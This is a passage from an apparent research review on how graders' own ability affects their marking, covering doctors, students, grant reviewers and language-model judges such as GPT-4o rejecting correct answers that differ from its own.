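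These remarks suggest how skill could make an examiner more severe. A doctor who always asks the extra question counts its absence as a fault, which a doctor who often forgets it may overlook. This resembles own-answer matching, except that the doctor's own practice serves as a minimum standard. Nothing in the remarks suggests that a resident would lose marks for doing better than the examiner. Expertise could also make an examiner more generous. One doctor gave a resident credit for checking information with the patient throughout the visit, because that had taken the doctor a while to learn.

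The examiners also compared the resident with others at the same stage of training, with practising doctors they had met, or with what would keep the patient safe. Many switched standards during a single encounter, and some could cite only a gut feeling. The explanation an examiner gives after choosing a mark may also not be the real reason for it. The interviews make some form of matching plausible in clinical marking, but they don't measure how much it affected the marks.

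### How better discrimination can look like severity

*Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Dunning and Patton, 2026) describes experiments that help explain why skilled graders might give lower marks. Dunning's laboratory showed people scientific headlines, some true and some reversed to make them false, such as the claim that water boils at a higher temperature at high altitude. People called the headlines true well over half the time. Those who did better on a science quiz were somewhat better at recognizing true headlines, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones.

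Suppose that graders of real work behave the same way. In an invented example, a novice accepts 70 of 100 good answers and 60 of 100 bad ones, while an expert accepts 75 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones. The expert looks harsher, passing about 53% of all the answers compared with the novice's 65%, but accepts more of the good ones. In signal-detection terms, the expert has higher discrimination than the novice (1.2 versus 0.3) and a nearly neutral threshold (−0.1) rather than a clearly lenient one (−0.4).

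Something similar could explain the doctors' marks. If so, asking skilled examiners to be more generous would be a mistake, because they would start passing the faults they are good at catching.

### Poor performers as graders

The best-known experiment on weak graders is in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999). The paper is famous for finding that poor performers overestimate themselves, but it also tested the prediction that they would be worse at recognizing competence in other people. The researchers gave 84 Cornell students a 20-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with part underlined, and the student had to decide whether that part was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. Four to six weeks later, the researchers invited back the 17 students in the bottom quarter, who had averaged 9.2 correct answers, and the 19 in the top quarter,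 who had averaged 16.4. Each received five other students' tests and estimated how many questions each student had got right.

| | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between marks given and true scores | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Total error over the five tests, in questions | 17.4 | 9.2 |
| Average error per test | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The weaker students could tell good tests from bad ones to some extent, but their errors were about twice as large as the top students'. Both groups also rated themselves again after the marking. The top students raised their estimates of how they ranked after seeing others do worse than expected. The bottom students did not lower theirs, even after seeing better tests than their own.

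This supports the idea that low ability limits how well graders can tell right answers from wrong ones. It can't rule out own-answer matching, because marking a multiple-choice grammar test mostly means answering the questions and comparing. The error totals also don't show whether weak graders were too harsh or too generous.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Each correlation came from only five tests, and the differences between the groups were significant, but not strongly so (p < 0.05 for the correlations and p < 0.02 for the errors). Students who rushed the grammar test may also have rushed the marking, so carelessness could explain both results.

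Kruger and Dunning's last experiment does more to rule out carelessness as an explanation, because they chose at random which students to train. They gave 140 students ten logic puzzles, then spent about ten minutes teaching half of the students how to solve such puzzles while the rest did an unrelated task. Everyone then marked their own original answers as right or wrong. On average, the trained students judged 9.3 of the ten answers correctly and the untrained students 6.3. Among students whose original scores were in the bottom quarter, the figures were 9.3 and 3.5.

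But these students were marking their own answers, which makes matching hard to avoid. Those in the bottom quarter had solved an average of 0.3 puzzles, so nearly all their answers were wrong, yet the untrained ones approved most of them. Training gave the others a new solution to compare with the old one. The experiment shows that learning to solve a problem improves marking, but not whether the learner now understands what makes an answer right or simply has a better answer to match.

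Kruger and Dunning expected weak performers to be poor judges in areas such as grammar and logic, where knowing the rules is much the same as performing well. They did not expect this in every area, since a basketball coach can recognize a good dunk without being able to do one, and an art appraiser can judge calligraphy without a steady hand.

### Which statistical objections matter

Critics have argued that the Dunning–Kruger effect is largely a statistical artifact. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) discusses three of their alternative explanations. One is regression to the mean. A very low score usually includes some bad luck, so people who get one will tend to rate themselves closer to the average than they scored. Another is that if everyone's self-estimates are imprecise and most people think they are above average, the lowest scorers will overestimate themselves most, even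 if they are no worse than others at judging themselves. The third is that people have no incentive to estimate carefully. A Scientific American article reported that nearly 80% of the unskilled students in one analysis estimated their own ability fairly well.

Kruger and Dunning replied that regression alone could not explain why training changed people's self-estimates. In his 2025 talk, Dunning added that researchers have examined the effect using established methods of correcting for statistical noise.

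Most of the objections concern self-ratings and don't affect the grammar-marking result. The researchers compared each mark with another student's known score, so a grader's inflated view of their own ability could not create the error by itself. Regression to the mean would tend to shrink the difference between the two groups' marking, because the researchers chose the groups by test score. Some of the bottom students had probably been unlucky and some of the top ones lucky, which would make the groups more alike in true ability than their scores suggest. The argument about noise is more relevant when people grade very good work, because nobody can overestimate a perfect score.

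### Answers better than the grader's own

*On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015) describes the problem of the "flawed evaluator", in which most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own and so fail to recognize superior ideas and genius in other people. Dunning described an experiment on this in an interview, SmartPlanet's *Q&A*. Participants took a test of logical reasoning, then looked at other students' completed tests and estimated how many answers each had got right. Everyone could spot a student with about four right out of 20, but on average they thought that a student with a perfect 20 had got only 12 or 13. Offering up to $50 for accurate estimates didn't help.

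Dunning's explanation was own-answer matching, and a rough calculation shows that this fits the numbers. Consider a grader who would get 13 of the 20 questions right and accepts only answers that match. A perfect test gets 13 marks. A test with four correct answers, spread evenly over the questions, agrees with the grader on about three of those. Of the seven questions the grader gets wrong, the weak student also gets between five and six wrong, and if half of these are the same mistake, they add about three more marks. The total is between five and six, which is close to the true score of four. So a matcher can be nearly right about weak work while badly undervaluing excellent work. (Cornell students averaged 12.9 on a similar 20-question logic test in the 1999 paper.)

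Simple uncertainty explains the results less well. An unsure grader might move every estimate halfway towards an average of 13, giving the perfect test 16 or 17 marks and the weak one eight or nine. Because scores can't exceed 20, any noise will pull the average estimate for a perfect test below 20, but the same noise should raise the estimate for a very weak test.

This is the most direct evidence from people that graders reward what they could have produced, but it comes from a short interview that gives rounded figures and no sample size. The weak tests could also have been easy to spot because they contained obvious mistakes. A stronger check would compare each grader's estimate for the perfect test with that grader's own score. If graders only gave credit for answers that matched their own, each would give the perfect test the score they had earned themselves, so a grader who scored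 8 would give it 8.

If graders do judge answers by whether they match their own, adding more graders may not help. Dunning warned that the "wisdom of crowds" can mislead when too few people recognize the best idea. Suppose that 40% of possible graders can solve a question and each accepts only their own answer. The larger the panel, the more likely a majority vote is to reject the correct answer, and a large panel will almost always reject it.

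### Language examiners

Spoken-language tests seem a natural place to look for effects of competence, because an examiner may speak the language less well than a strong candidate. But researchers have often compared native with non-native examiners instead of testing how well the examiners speak. Being a native speaker is a weak measure of ability, since some non-native examiners have an excellent command of the language and some native speakers know little about assessing it.

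The results conflict. *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment* (2019) found that whether raters were native speakers was the strongest predictor among the characteristics studied. For *Native and Non-Native Raters of L2 Speaking Performance*, Bogorevich had 23 North American and 23 Russian raters mark recordings of 75 speakers of English as a second language, whose first languages were Arabic, Chinese or Russian. Using the many-facet Rasch model, Bogorevich found no radical difference between the two groups, but the non-native raters were more lenient towards students who shared their first language.

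That leniency may arise because Russian raters understand Russian-accented English better, which would make their marks more accurate. Or they may overlook mistakes that they make themselves, which would be closer to own-answer matching. Comparing their marks for accent with their marks for grammar might help distinguish these explanations, since a familiar accent makes speech easier to follow but doesn't make the grammar more correct.

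The 2019 study gave a short online course to some of the harshest and most lenient raters. The course greatly reduced the influence of their backgrounds and attitudes on their ratings, at least in the short run. A course that brief could hardly have improved anyone's English much, so background probably affected where these raters set their threshold more than what they could hear.

### Students who grade each other

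Online courses with thousands of students often rely on the students to mark each other's work. Every grader has also submitted the assignment, so researchers can measure each grader's own ability at it. *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech et al., 2013) analysed 63,199 peer grades from two runs of a Stanford course on designing websites and other interfaces. Students had to assess a practice submission correctly before they could grade others. Each then graded five submissions, including a hidden test case that about 160 students graded.

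One of their models links a student's reliability as a grader to the student's own mark:

*z* ~ Normal(*s*ᵤ + *b*ᵥ, 1 / (*θ*₁*s*ᵥ + *θ*₀))

Here *z* is the mark that grader *v* gives to student *u*'s work. Its expected value is the work's true score, *s*ᵤ, plus the grader's bias, *b*ᵥ, which is negative for a severe grader. The second term is the variance, or how widely the grader's marks scatter around that value. It depends on the grader's own score, *s*ᵥ, and on two constants shared by all graders, *θ*₁ and *θ*₀. If *θ*₁ is positive, the marks that better students give scatter less.

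For example, let *θ*₁ be 0.0002 and *θ*₀ be zero (invented values). The marks given by a grader who scored 50% on the assignment would have a variance of 100, or a typical scatter of 10 percentage points. The scatter would fall to about 7.5 points for a grader who scored 90%. When the model combined their marks, it would give the higher-scoring grader's mark 1.8 times the weight.

The platform usually took the median of four peer grades. On the test cases, this method's typical error was 7.95 percentage points in the first run of the course and 6.43 in the second. The model with the formula above reduced these errors to 5.30 and 4.73. Correcting only for each grader's bias, and treating all graders as equally reliable, reduced them to 5.42 and 4.84, and Piech and colleagues attributed 95% of the improvement to that correction. Knowing how good the graders were at the assignment added little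 once the model had allowed for how harsh they were.

Ability may still have a substantial effect on how well graders tell better work from worse, because the practice submission may have kept out some of the weakest graders, and a handful of grades per student gives little information about reliability. Students with better marks were generally more reliable graders, although the very best were slightly less accurate than those just below them. Harshness also rose almost steadily with the graders' own scores, much as in Kogan and colleagues' study of doctors.

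Bias also depended on how the work compared with the student's own, and was smallest when the two were of about the same standard. The best students marked the worst submissions too low, while the worst students marked the best submissions notably too high. If weak graders rewarded only what they could have produced, those excellent submissions should have lost marks, as excellent tests did in Dunning's logic experiment.

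The tasks may explain the difference. A logic question has one right answer, so a grader who reached a different answer has a reason to reject the correct one. A student grading a website design, which has no single right answer, may be impressed by work they couldn't have done themselves, as Kruger and Dunning's art appraiser can be by fine calligraphy. The student also has a scoring guide that lists what to look for.

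The difference could also come from how the researchers defined the true score. Dunning took it from an answer key, while Piech and colleagues derived it from the students' own marks, using the class average for the test cases and the model's estimate for other work. If most of the class missed what made a design excellent, its "true" score would be too low, and a weak student who gave it a high mark might have been right. The best students could also have given poor designs low marks because they saw faults that their classmates missed. The model would then have treated their better judgement as severity and corrected for it.

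## What peer review shows about expertise and closeness to the work

Scientists decide which research gets funded and published largely by reviewing one another's work. The reviewers are all competent scientists, but one may have spent a career on the exact subject of a proposal while another knows only the wider field. Researchers can tell them apart by their publications and compare their verdicts. Sometimes they can also check the scores against later results. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) did this for more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, so the scores partly predicted how the research would turn out.

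But reviewers who know a subject well also have a stake in it. They may want their own field to get the money, or a rival to miss out. Of two large studies of research funding, one found that reviewers closer to the work judged it more favorably, and the other found that they judged it more harshly.

### Randomly assigned evaluators

Funders usually pick reviewers for their expertise, so specialists and non-specialists may see different proposals. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning proposals in an American medical school's grant competition on diseases of the hormone system. The first stage drew 150 single-author proposals for new ideas, each about six pages long. The researchers recruited 142 evaluators from the school's faculty, in three groups of roughly equal size: people who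 had published on these diseases, people who hadn't but had written papers with someone who had, and people with no link to the subject. All were accomplished scientists, with 101 publications on average.

Each evaluator scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact on care, patients or research. That produced 2,130 scores, about 14 per proposal. Evaluators did not know who wrote the proposals or who else was scoring them, and the authors did not know who scored their proposals.

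A librarian tagged each proposal with terms from the standard vocabulary for indexing medical papers. By comparing these tags with the ones on an evaluator's own papers, the researchers ranked every pairing from closest (near 0) to most distant (1). They then fitted this equation:

score = *β* × distance + *δ* + *η* + error

*δ* is how generous the evaluator is overall, and *η* is how well the proposal does with all evaluators. They play similar roles to severity and quality in the Rasch model. *β* is the effect of distance, a bias that depends on which evaluator is paired with which proposal.

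Other things being equal, evaluators scored the most distant proposals nearly a point higher than the closest ones (*β* = 0.86, standard error 0.33). That is about half the typical variation in scores (1.7 points) that remained after accounting for the evaluator and the proposal. The effect grew steadily with distance and appeared in nearly all the evaluators.

Ignorance alone would not produce this pattern. If distant evaluators were guessing more, their scores would vary more, but the spread was the same at every distance. Boudreau and colleagues also looked for signs of rivalry. They expected evaluators who wanted to hold back competitors to be especially harsh on the closest proposals, or on close proposals that were also highly novel, and they found neither. The evidence against rivalry is weaker, because rivalry could also increase gradually with closeness, and the estimate for close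 and novel proposals was so imprecise that a fairly large effect could have gone unnoticed.

Their preferred explanation is that specialists notice more about a proposal, and that most of what they notice is flaws. Anyone can see the promise of a new treatment, but it takes detailed knowledge to see why the experiment won't work. The more skilled doctors may have given residents lower marks for the same reason.

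The experiment had no later outcomes to show whether the specialists were right. Ranking the proposals by only their closest evaluators' scores moved each one by an average of 32 places, compared with the ranking from all the scores. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places, and some movement is expected because a ranking based on fewer scores is noisier. When the researchers statistically removed some of the noise, the specialists' ranking moved further from the general one, but only among the better proposals. Boudreau and colleagues take this as a sign that specialists can see finer differences in good work. The result does suggest that the disagreement was systematic, but it doesn't show who was right.

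### Highly novel proposals

The same experiment also touched on the harder case of work that goes beyond what any of the evaluators know. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of tags that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Using 689 scores of proposals from inside the university, for which they had the authors' track records, they estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel (standard error 0.64). Nearly all of the drop occurred in the most novel fifth of proposals. Among more conventional proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score.

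Randomly assigning evaluators to proposals can't show whether novelty itself lowered the scores, because novelty is a property of the proposal. Very novel ideas may really be worse on average. The researchers controlled for the author's record, the topic and the format, but Boudreau (2026) says in a later review, *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, that the result describes how evaluators scored novel work and does not show that novelty caused the low scores. If the evaluators did undervalue novel ideas, specialists seem to have done so about as much as everyone else, and averaging more scores would not have corrected the error.

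### Separating information from bias

At the NIH, closeness to the reviewers helped applicants. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area. The design and figures below come from an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), which covers almost 100,000 applications.

An NIH committee usually has 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who are appointed for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. Up to three reviewers assess each application first, then the committee discusses the better ones and everyone votes. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She compared applicants at the same meeting who were related to the same number of members but to different numbers of permanent members, because good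 scientists get cited more and comparing cited with uncited applicants would be misleading. Permanent and temporary members had similar scientific qualifications, but permanent members had more influence. Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as if the application's quality had improved by a quarter of a standard deviation.

To tell whether this was favouritism, Li needed to measure the quality of rejected applications too. The NIH expected so much preliminary work that applicants had often nearly finished the research before they applied, and many published it even without the grant. Li matched application titles to papers the same applicant published soon afterwards, too soon for the grant to have affected them, and counted their citations.

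In Li's model, a reviewer forms an estimate of an application's quality and compares it with *U*, the value of spending the money elsewhere. For unrelated work, the reviewer recommends funding if the estimate is above *U*. For related work, the bar is *U* − *B*, where *B* is the reviewer's bias, but the estimate is also more accurate. Better information should help strong applicants and hurt weak ones, while favouritism should help both. In signal-detection terms, information improves discrimination and favouritism lowers the threshold. Some invented figures show the difference:

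| Reviewers | Strong applications funded | Weak applications funded |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the work | 30% | 10% |
| Better informed, no bias | 40% | 5% |
| Biased in favour, no better informed | 39% | 15% |
| Both | 50% | 8% |

Looking only at strong applications, one could not tell better information from favouritism. The weak ones separate them.

Li found that closely related reviewers brought both better information and favouritism. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) explains that applications that went on to earn more citations were more likely to get funding, and that this link was stronger when the committee included closely related reviewers. Li estimated that excluding those reviewers would lower the average quality of funded research by about 3%, because the benefit of their information slightly outweighed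 the harm from their favouritism.

"Bias" here means a higher chance of funding for work of the same measured quality. If related reviewers recognized merits that don't show up in citations, Li's method would count some of their knowledge as bias.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies could be right, because a reviewer can be more aware of a proposal's flaws and still want it to succeed. Which effect is stronger would then depend on the setting, and the two studies' settings differed in several ways.

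Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness by overlap in subject matter, while Li used citations. A specialist who thinks an applicant's approach is hopeless may work on the same subject but never cite the applicant's work, so Li's related reviewers were probably more sympathetic to begin with. This difference could explain much of the disagreement between the studies, even if reviewers behaved the same way in both settings.

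The NIH reviewers also knew who the applicants were, and they discussed the applications together. Knowing the names doesn't always make specialists generous. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), reviewers could see who had applied, and those who rated their own expertise higher still tended to give harsher scores. (Self-rated expertise may partly measure confidence.)

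Discussion doesn't seem to be necessary for specialists to be generous either. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) covers 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder, and uses the scores reviewers gave on their own before the committee met. It measures closeness by comparing the text of each proposal with the reviewer's publications. Specialists were slightly more generous, averaging 2.85 on a five-step scale where 1 is best, against 3.01 for the others. But the foundation's staff chose the reviewers for each proposal, so the specialists may have received better proposals.

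Another possibility is that reviewers favour their own school of thought. Li quotes an NIH reviewer, a neurotoxicologist, who recalled thinking that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) found that reviewers for the journal *PLOS ONE* favoured authors who were closer to them in the co-author network. Even distant reviewers were more favourable than very distant ones, though neither group had much to gain from doing the author a favour. The researchers concluded that scientists from different schools hold different views about what makes research valid.

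This is peer review's closest parallel to own-answer matching. Reviewers may accept a method without much thought if they would have chosen it themselves, and see it as a mistake if they would have chosen another. But people who share a method also understand it better, and only a comparison with outcomes, like Li's, can distinguish the effect of that understanding from a preference for their own method.

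Because assignment was random, the medical-school result is the best evidence that knowledge of a subject itself makes reviewers harsher. The favour that other studies found could come from personal ties, loyalty to an approach or the way funders assign reviewers. Nobody has varied these one at a time.

### Whose scores predict success?

Specialists' scores were also better predictions in the Novo Nordisk data, where Franzoni and colleagues followed funded projects for at least five years. When a reviewer was among the quarter of reviewers closest to the proposal's subject, each step down the scale went with 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations. Other reviewers' scores had no significant relation to the outcome. Having published in *Science* or *Nature* gave reviewers more influence over the decision but did not make their scores more predictive.

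Specialists were more accurate than non-specialists when they gave a project a poor score, but less accurate when they gave it a top score, which was often too high. They seem to be good at spotting weak work in their own area but too optimistic about the rest. Asking several specialists wouldn't fix this if they all shared this optimism.

As is common in studies of selection, outcomes are missing for rejected proposals, so the data on poor scores come only from proposals that were funded anyway. The researchers corrected for this by assuming that a reviewer's workload affected the funding decision but not how well the research turned out. They could not fully correct for how staff had matched reviewers to proposals.

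In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) collected forecasts of the results of 100 social-science projects. Academics did slightly better than other people, but expertise in the particular field made no difference, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. However, forecasting the size of an effect doesn't require finding the flaws in a research plan.

Franzoni (2025), in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, registered a randomized trial that could help settle the matter. Biomedical scientists predict how research projects will turn out, and the researchers compare the predictions with the actual results. The trial randomly assigns each scientist a project close to their own work or one further away. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026), in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*,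 planned to run it until mid-March 2026. Like the medical-school experiment, the trial uses random assignment, but it also has known outcomes, which that experiment lacked.

### Adding a specialist to the panel

Journals have tried adding a reviewer with a particular skill. Boudreau's review of 52 published experiments describes a 2025 trial by Rethlefsen and colleagues at three BMJ group journals. For a random half of 400 manuscripts that summarized existing research, editors tried to recruit a librarian who specialized in literature searches. Those manuscripts were 13.8 percentage points more likely than the others to be rejected at the first decision (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 23.8). Among the manuscripts that were revised, the reporting of searches was not significantly better. Boudreau notes that this comparison may hide a benefit, because the librarians may already have helped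 editors reject the worst papers.

In an earlier trial at a Spanish medical journal, Cobo and colleagues (2007) tested the effects of a statistical reviewer and a checklist of things to look for. Papers improved by 5.5 points more with the statistician than with ordinary review, on a scale where first drafts averaged 84.5. The checklist made almost no difference. Telling reviewers what to check may not help much if they lack the knowledge to check it.

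Both trials added a reviewer instead of replacing one, so any extra reviewer might have had some of the same effect. Boudreau concludes that the choice of reviewer affects verdicts more than procedures do, but the strongest evidence for this is his own 2016 experiment.

### Proposals and answers

A research proposal rarely has a right answer. Stafford, in *Distributed Peer Review*, contrasts funding decisions with laboratory reasoning tasks, which usually do. When Li or Franzoni and colleagues call a score accurate, they mean it agreed with later publications and citations, which depend on fashion and the size of the field as well as on merit. Funding a project that earns few citations may therefore have been a reasonable gamble, unlike accepting a wrong answer to a mathematics question, which is plainly a mistake.

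Closeness is also different from ability. All the evaluators at the medical school could do excellent research, and the distant ones just knew less about that subject, so the study can't show how someone unable to do the work would have marked it. Reviewers compete for money and reputation, which gives them reasons to misreport what they think. A language model doesn't compete for research funding, although it may favour text or answers like its own, as a later section discusses.

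### Language models as reviewers

Researchers have begun to compare language models' reviews with editors' decisions. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) covers 300 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. All three models tested gave higher ratings to accepted papers than to rejected ones, but they used a narrower range of the scale than people did, and Gemini gave generous ratings even to some rejected papers. Models that could separate accepted from rejected papers could not necessarily make finer distinctions among the good ones. In finance and accounting, *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) also relates a model's scores to editorial outcomes, and traces the information in those scores to the model's marks for correctness and exposition.

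Agreement with editors is a weak test of competence, because the editors relied on human reviewers who may share the same blind spots. Citations are a more independent test. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) had a GPT model compare papers in pairs and ranked them by the results. Papers in the model's higher tiers later earned more citations on average than those in its lower tiers, and the same was true of the tiers that people chose.

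But the model favoured different subjects than human reviewers did. Of the ICLR 2023 submissions on learning theory, the mathematical study of what machines can learn, it would have accepted 10%, while human reviewers accepted 43%. It favoured applied fields such as robotics more than the reviewers did. A grader that couldn't follow the proofs might well reject papers in this way.

The human rate is not a fixed standard either. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, analysed 50,289 ICLR papers and found that the same score corresponded to different chances of acceptance in different topics. The topics' reviewer pools only partly overlap, so a high score may reflect a good paper or generous reviewers. Learning theorists might score each other's papers generously, or the model might prefer papers with practical uses. To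 find out whether the model rejected papers because of its own limited ability, one would have to test it on the mathematics in them.

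## What a judge's own ability predicts about its mistakes

Researchers can test whether a language model is able to answer the questions it grades by asking it those questions. Judges make more mistakes when grading questions they can't answer, but studies differ on whether they accept too many wrong answers or reject too many correct ones. It is also hard to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the questions' difficulty.

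### One verification, step by step

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a wrong verdict by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was judging a small model's solution to a probability problem without a reference answer. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one blue, one green, one orange, one red and one violet. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and then Bob moves a random ball from his bag to hers. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents? After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds six balls, two of them the same colour. The bags match only if Bob returns one of those two, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. The small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had answered 1/3.

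GPT-4o's prompt contained instructions to look for mistakes, explain its thinking and finish with a verdict, but none to solve the problem. GPT-4o restated the problem and correctly noted that Bob has to return a ball of the colour Alice moved. It also agreed with the solution that Bob has six balls to choose from and that two of them would work. It then worked out its own answer, in which it wrote that only one specific ball of the six would work and gave the probability as 1/5 (one ball in six would be 1/6). It rejected the solution's answer of 1/3 because it did not match its own.

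GPT-4o had already accepted both numbers and could have confirmed the answer by dividing two by six. Its explanation describes own-answer matching almost exactly. But the stated reason for a verdict may not be the real one, as with the doctors Kogan and colleagues interviewed. Zhou and colleagues therefore also looked for patterns across many verdicts.

### Hard questions and false rejects

The researchers used 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, to answer questions and to judge the answers. The 4,444 questions came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 mathematics problems, from primary-school to olympiad level, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. Each model answered each question 64 times. The researchers used these answers to calculate a solve rate for every model and a difficulty for every question, defined as the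 average share of correct answers across the 15 models. Each model then judged answers from all 15 models without a reference answer. The researchers chose up to eight answers per model and question, half of them wrong where possible.

As questions got harder, judges in all the model families accepted fewer of the correct answers in all three subjects. The share of wrong answers they accepted showed no steady trend. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic grading, cites this study as finding that judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of the questions, against 0.6% in the easiest.

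If a judge couldn't tell right from wrong on hard questions, it should accept more wrong answers and reject more correct ones. A judge that checks whether answers match its own should mainly reject more correct ones. It would still reject most wrong answers, because two wrong answers to an open-ended question seldom agree. The results look more like matching, although a judge that became both more cautious and less able to tell right from wrong on hard questions could produce the same pattern.

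To look for matching more directly, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's explanations and check whether GPT-4o had done any of its own work on the problem and, if so, whether that work contained a mistake. The share of false rejects with such a mistake rose with difficulty, reaching 39.1% on the hard set. They conclude that the judge's own faulty solutions are a large cause of false rejects.

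The true share could be higher, because a judge may compare an answer with one it never writes down. It could also be lower, because a judge may lean towards rejecting an answer for some other reason and then make a false claim to justify it. GPT-4.1-mini had the correct answer and instructions to treat any reasoning that contradicted it as mistaken, and an argument for rejecting a correct answer is likely to contradict that answer somewhere.

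Some of the other false rejects may not be mistakes. The researchers counted an answer as correct if its final result was right, regardless of the reasoning. A weak model will sometimes reach the right option on a hard multiple-choice question through bad reasoning, and a judge could reasonably reject the answer for that. Lucky answers probably make up a larger share of the correct answers to hard questions than to easy ones, which would exaggerate the effect of difficulty.

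### Better-hidden mistakes

Wrong answers were harder to catch when they came from stronger models. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so harder questions can't explain the difference.

Judges also accepted slightly more of the correct answers from stronger models. Suppose, using invented figures, that Qwen2.5-72B accepted 85% of Llama's correct answers and 95% of those from Qwen3, the stronger model. Its discrimination, *d′*, would then be 1.5 for Llama's answers and 0.7 for Qwen3's, so it would be worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones when grading Qwen3. Its threshold, *c*, would fall from −0.3 to −1.3, so it would also be more lenient with Qwen3.

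Weaker models often make mistakes that a judge can spot without knowing the correct answer. One problem asked for the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that the sum is odd when exactly one of the numbers is 2. It then added that case to the even ones, got a probability of 1 and declared an odd sum impossible. A judge can reject this answer because it contradicts itself, even without working out that the correct probability is 13/18. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic calculation errors and missing final answers. The stronger the model, the fewer of its wrong answers had such faults.

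Matching could also contribute, if a stronger model's mistakes are more often ones the judge would have made. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, which makes shared mistakes more likely, but Zhou and colleagues found a similar decline for nearly every judge. Errors in the answer key are another possible cause, because a strong model gives few wrong answers, so correct answers marked as incorrect make up more of its supposed mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. Zhou and colleagues ran several extra checks to catch such cases, so these errors probably explain only a small part of such a large decline.

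A judge is more useful for filtering the answers of weaker models because their mistakes are more obvious. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B outscored the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points. The gap shrank to 2.5 points when GPT-4o first removed the answers it judged wrong. Filtering helped the strongest models little, and it made little difference whether the judge was GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

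### Does solving ability predict judging ability?

Zhou and colleagues also compared each judge's solve rate with its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. Across all questions, better solvers were better judges, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they split the questions by difficulty, the relationship held only for questions of medium difficulty.

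On questions that the models answered correctly 40 to 50% of the time, their solving and judging performance correlated at more than 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy levelled off as solving ability rose. Where the average model succeeded 20 to 30% of the time, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% as judges. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all the very easy problems, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 percentage points. A judge that can solve a problem may still miss a subtle mistake in someone else's solution.

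The results on hard problems are also evidence against pure matching. On open-ended questions, a pure matcher accepts correct answers only to the questions it can solve and rejects nearly all wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy would therefore be about 70% with a solve rate of 40% (the average of 40% and 100%) and about 80% with a solve rate of 60%. Qwen3-32B was better at solving the problems but did not show that gain in balanced accuracy, so something else must have limited its judging.

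The best evidence for matching comes from the hard reasoning questions, where balanced accuracy fell below 50%. A judge that can't tell right from wrong would do no worse than guessing, but a matcher, which accepts only answers that agree with its own, could. Some of these questions had three options (yes, no and uncertain). A matcher that always picks a wrong option rejects every correct answer. If wrong choices are spread evenly, it picks the same wrong option as the policy half the time, so it rejects only half of the wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, the average of 0% and 50%. With ten options, as in the knowledge questions, two wrong choices differ eight times out of nine, so balanced accuracy rises to 44%. For open-ended mathematics problems it is close to 50%. That would explain why the researchers saw balanced accuracy below 50% only in the reasoning questions.

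A mistake that is easy for anyone to make could also push accuracy below 50%. One question was whether it follows from platypuses being mammals that they are reptiles. The official answer is "uncertain", because the question doesn't rule out an animal being both. Qwen2.5-72B marked a correct "uncertain" as wrong on the grounds that the answer should be "no", as many people would.

The main results held when Zhou and colleagues tried two other prompts, a judge with 235 billion parameters, and two models that reason at length before giving a verdict. But unlike the other judges, the reasoning models caught more wrong answers as questions got easier.

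### What a reference answer changes

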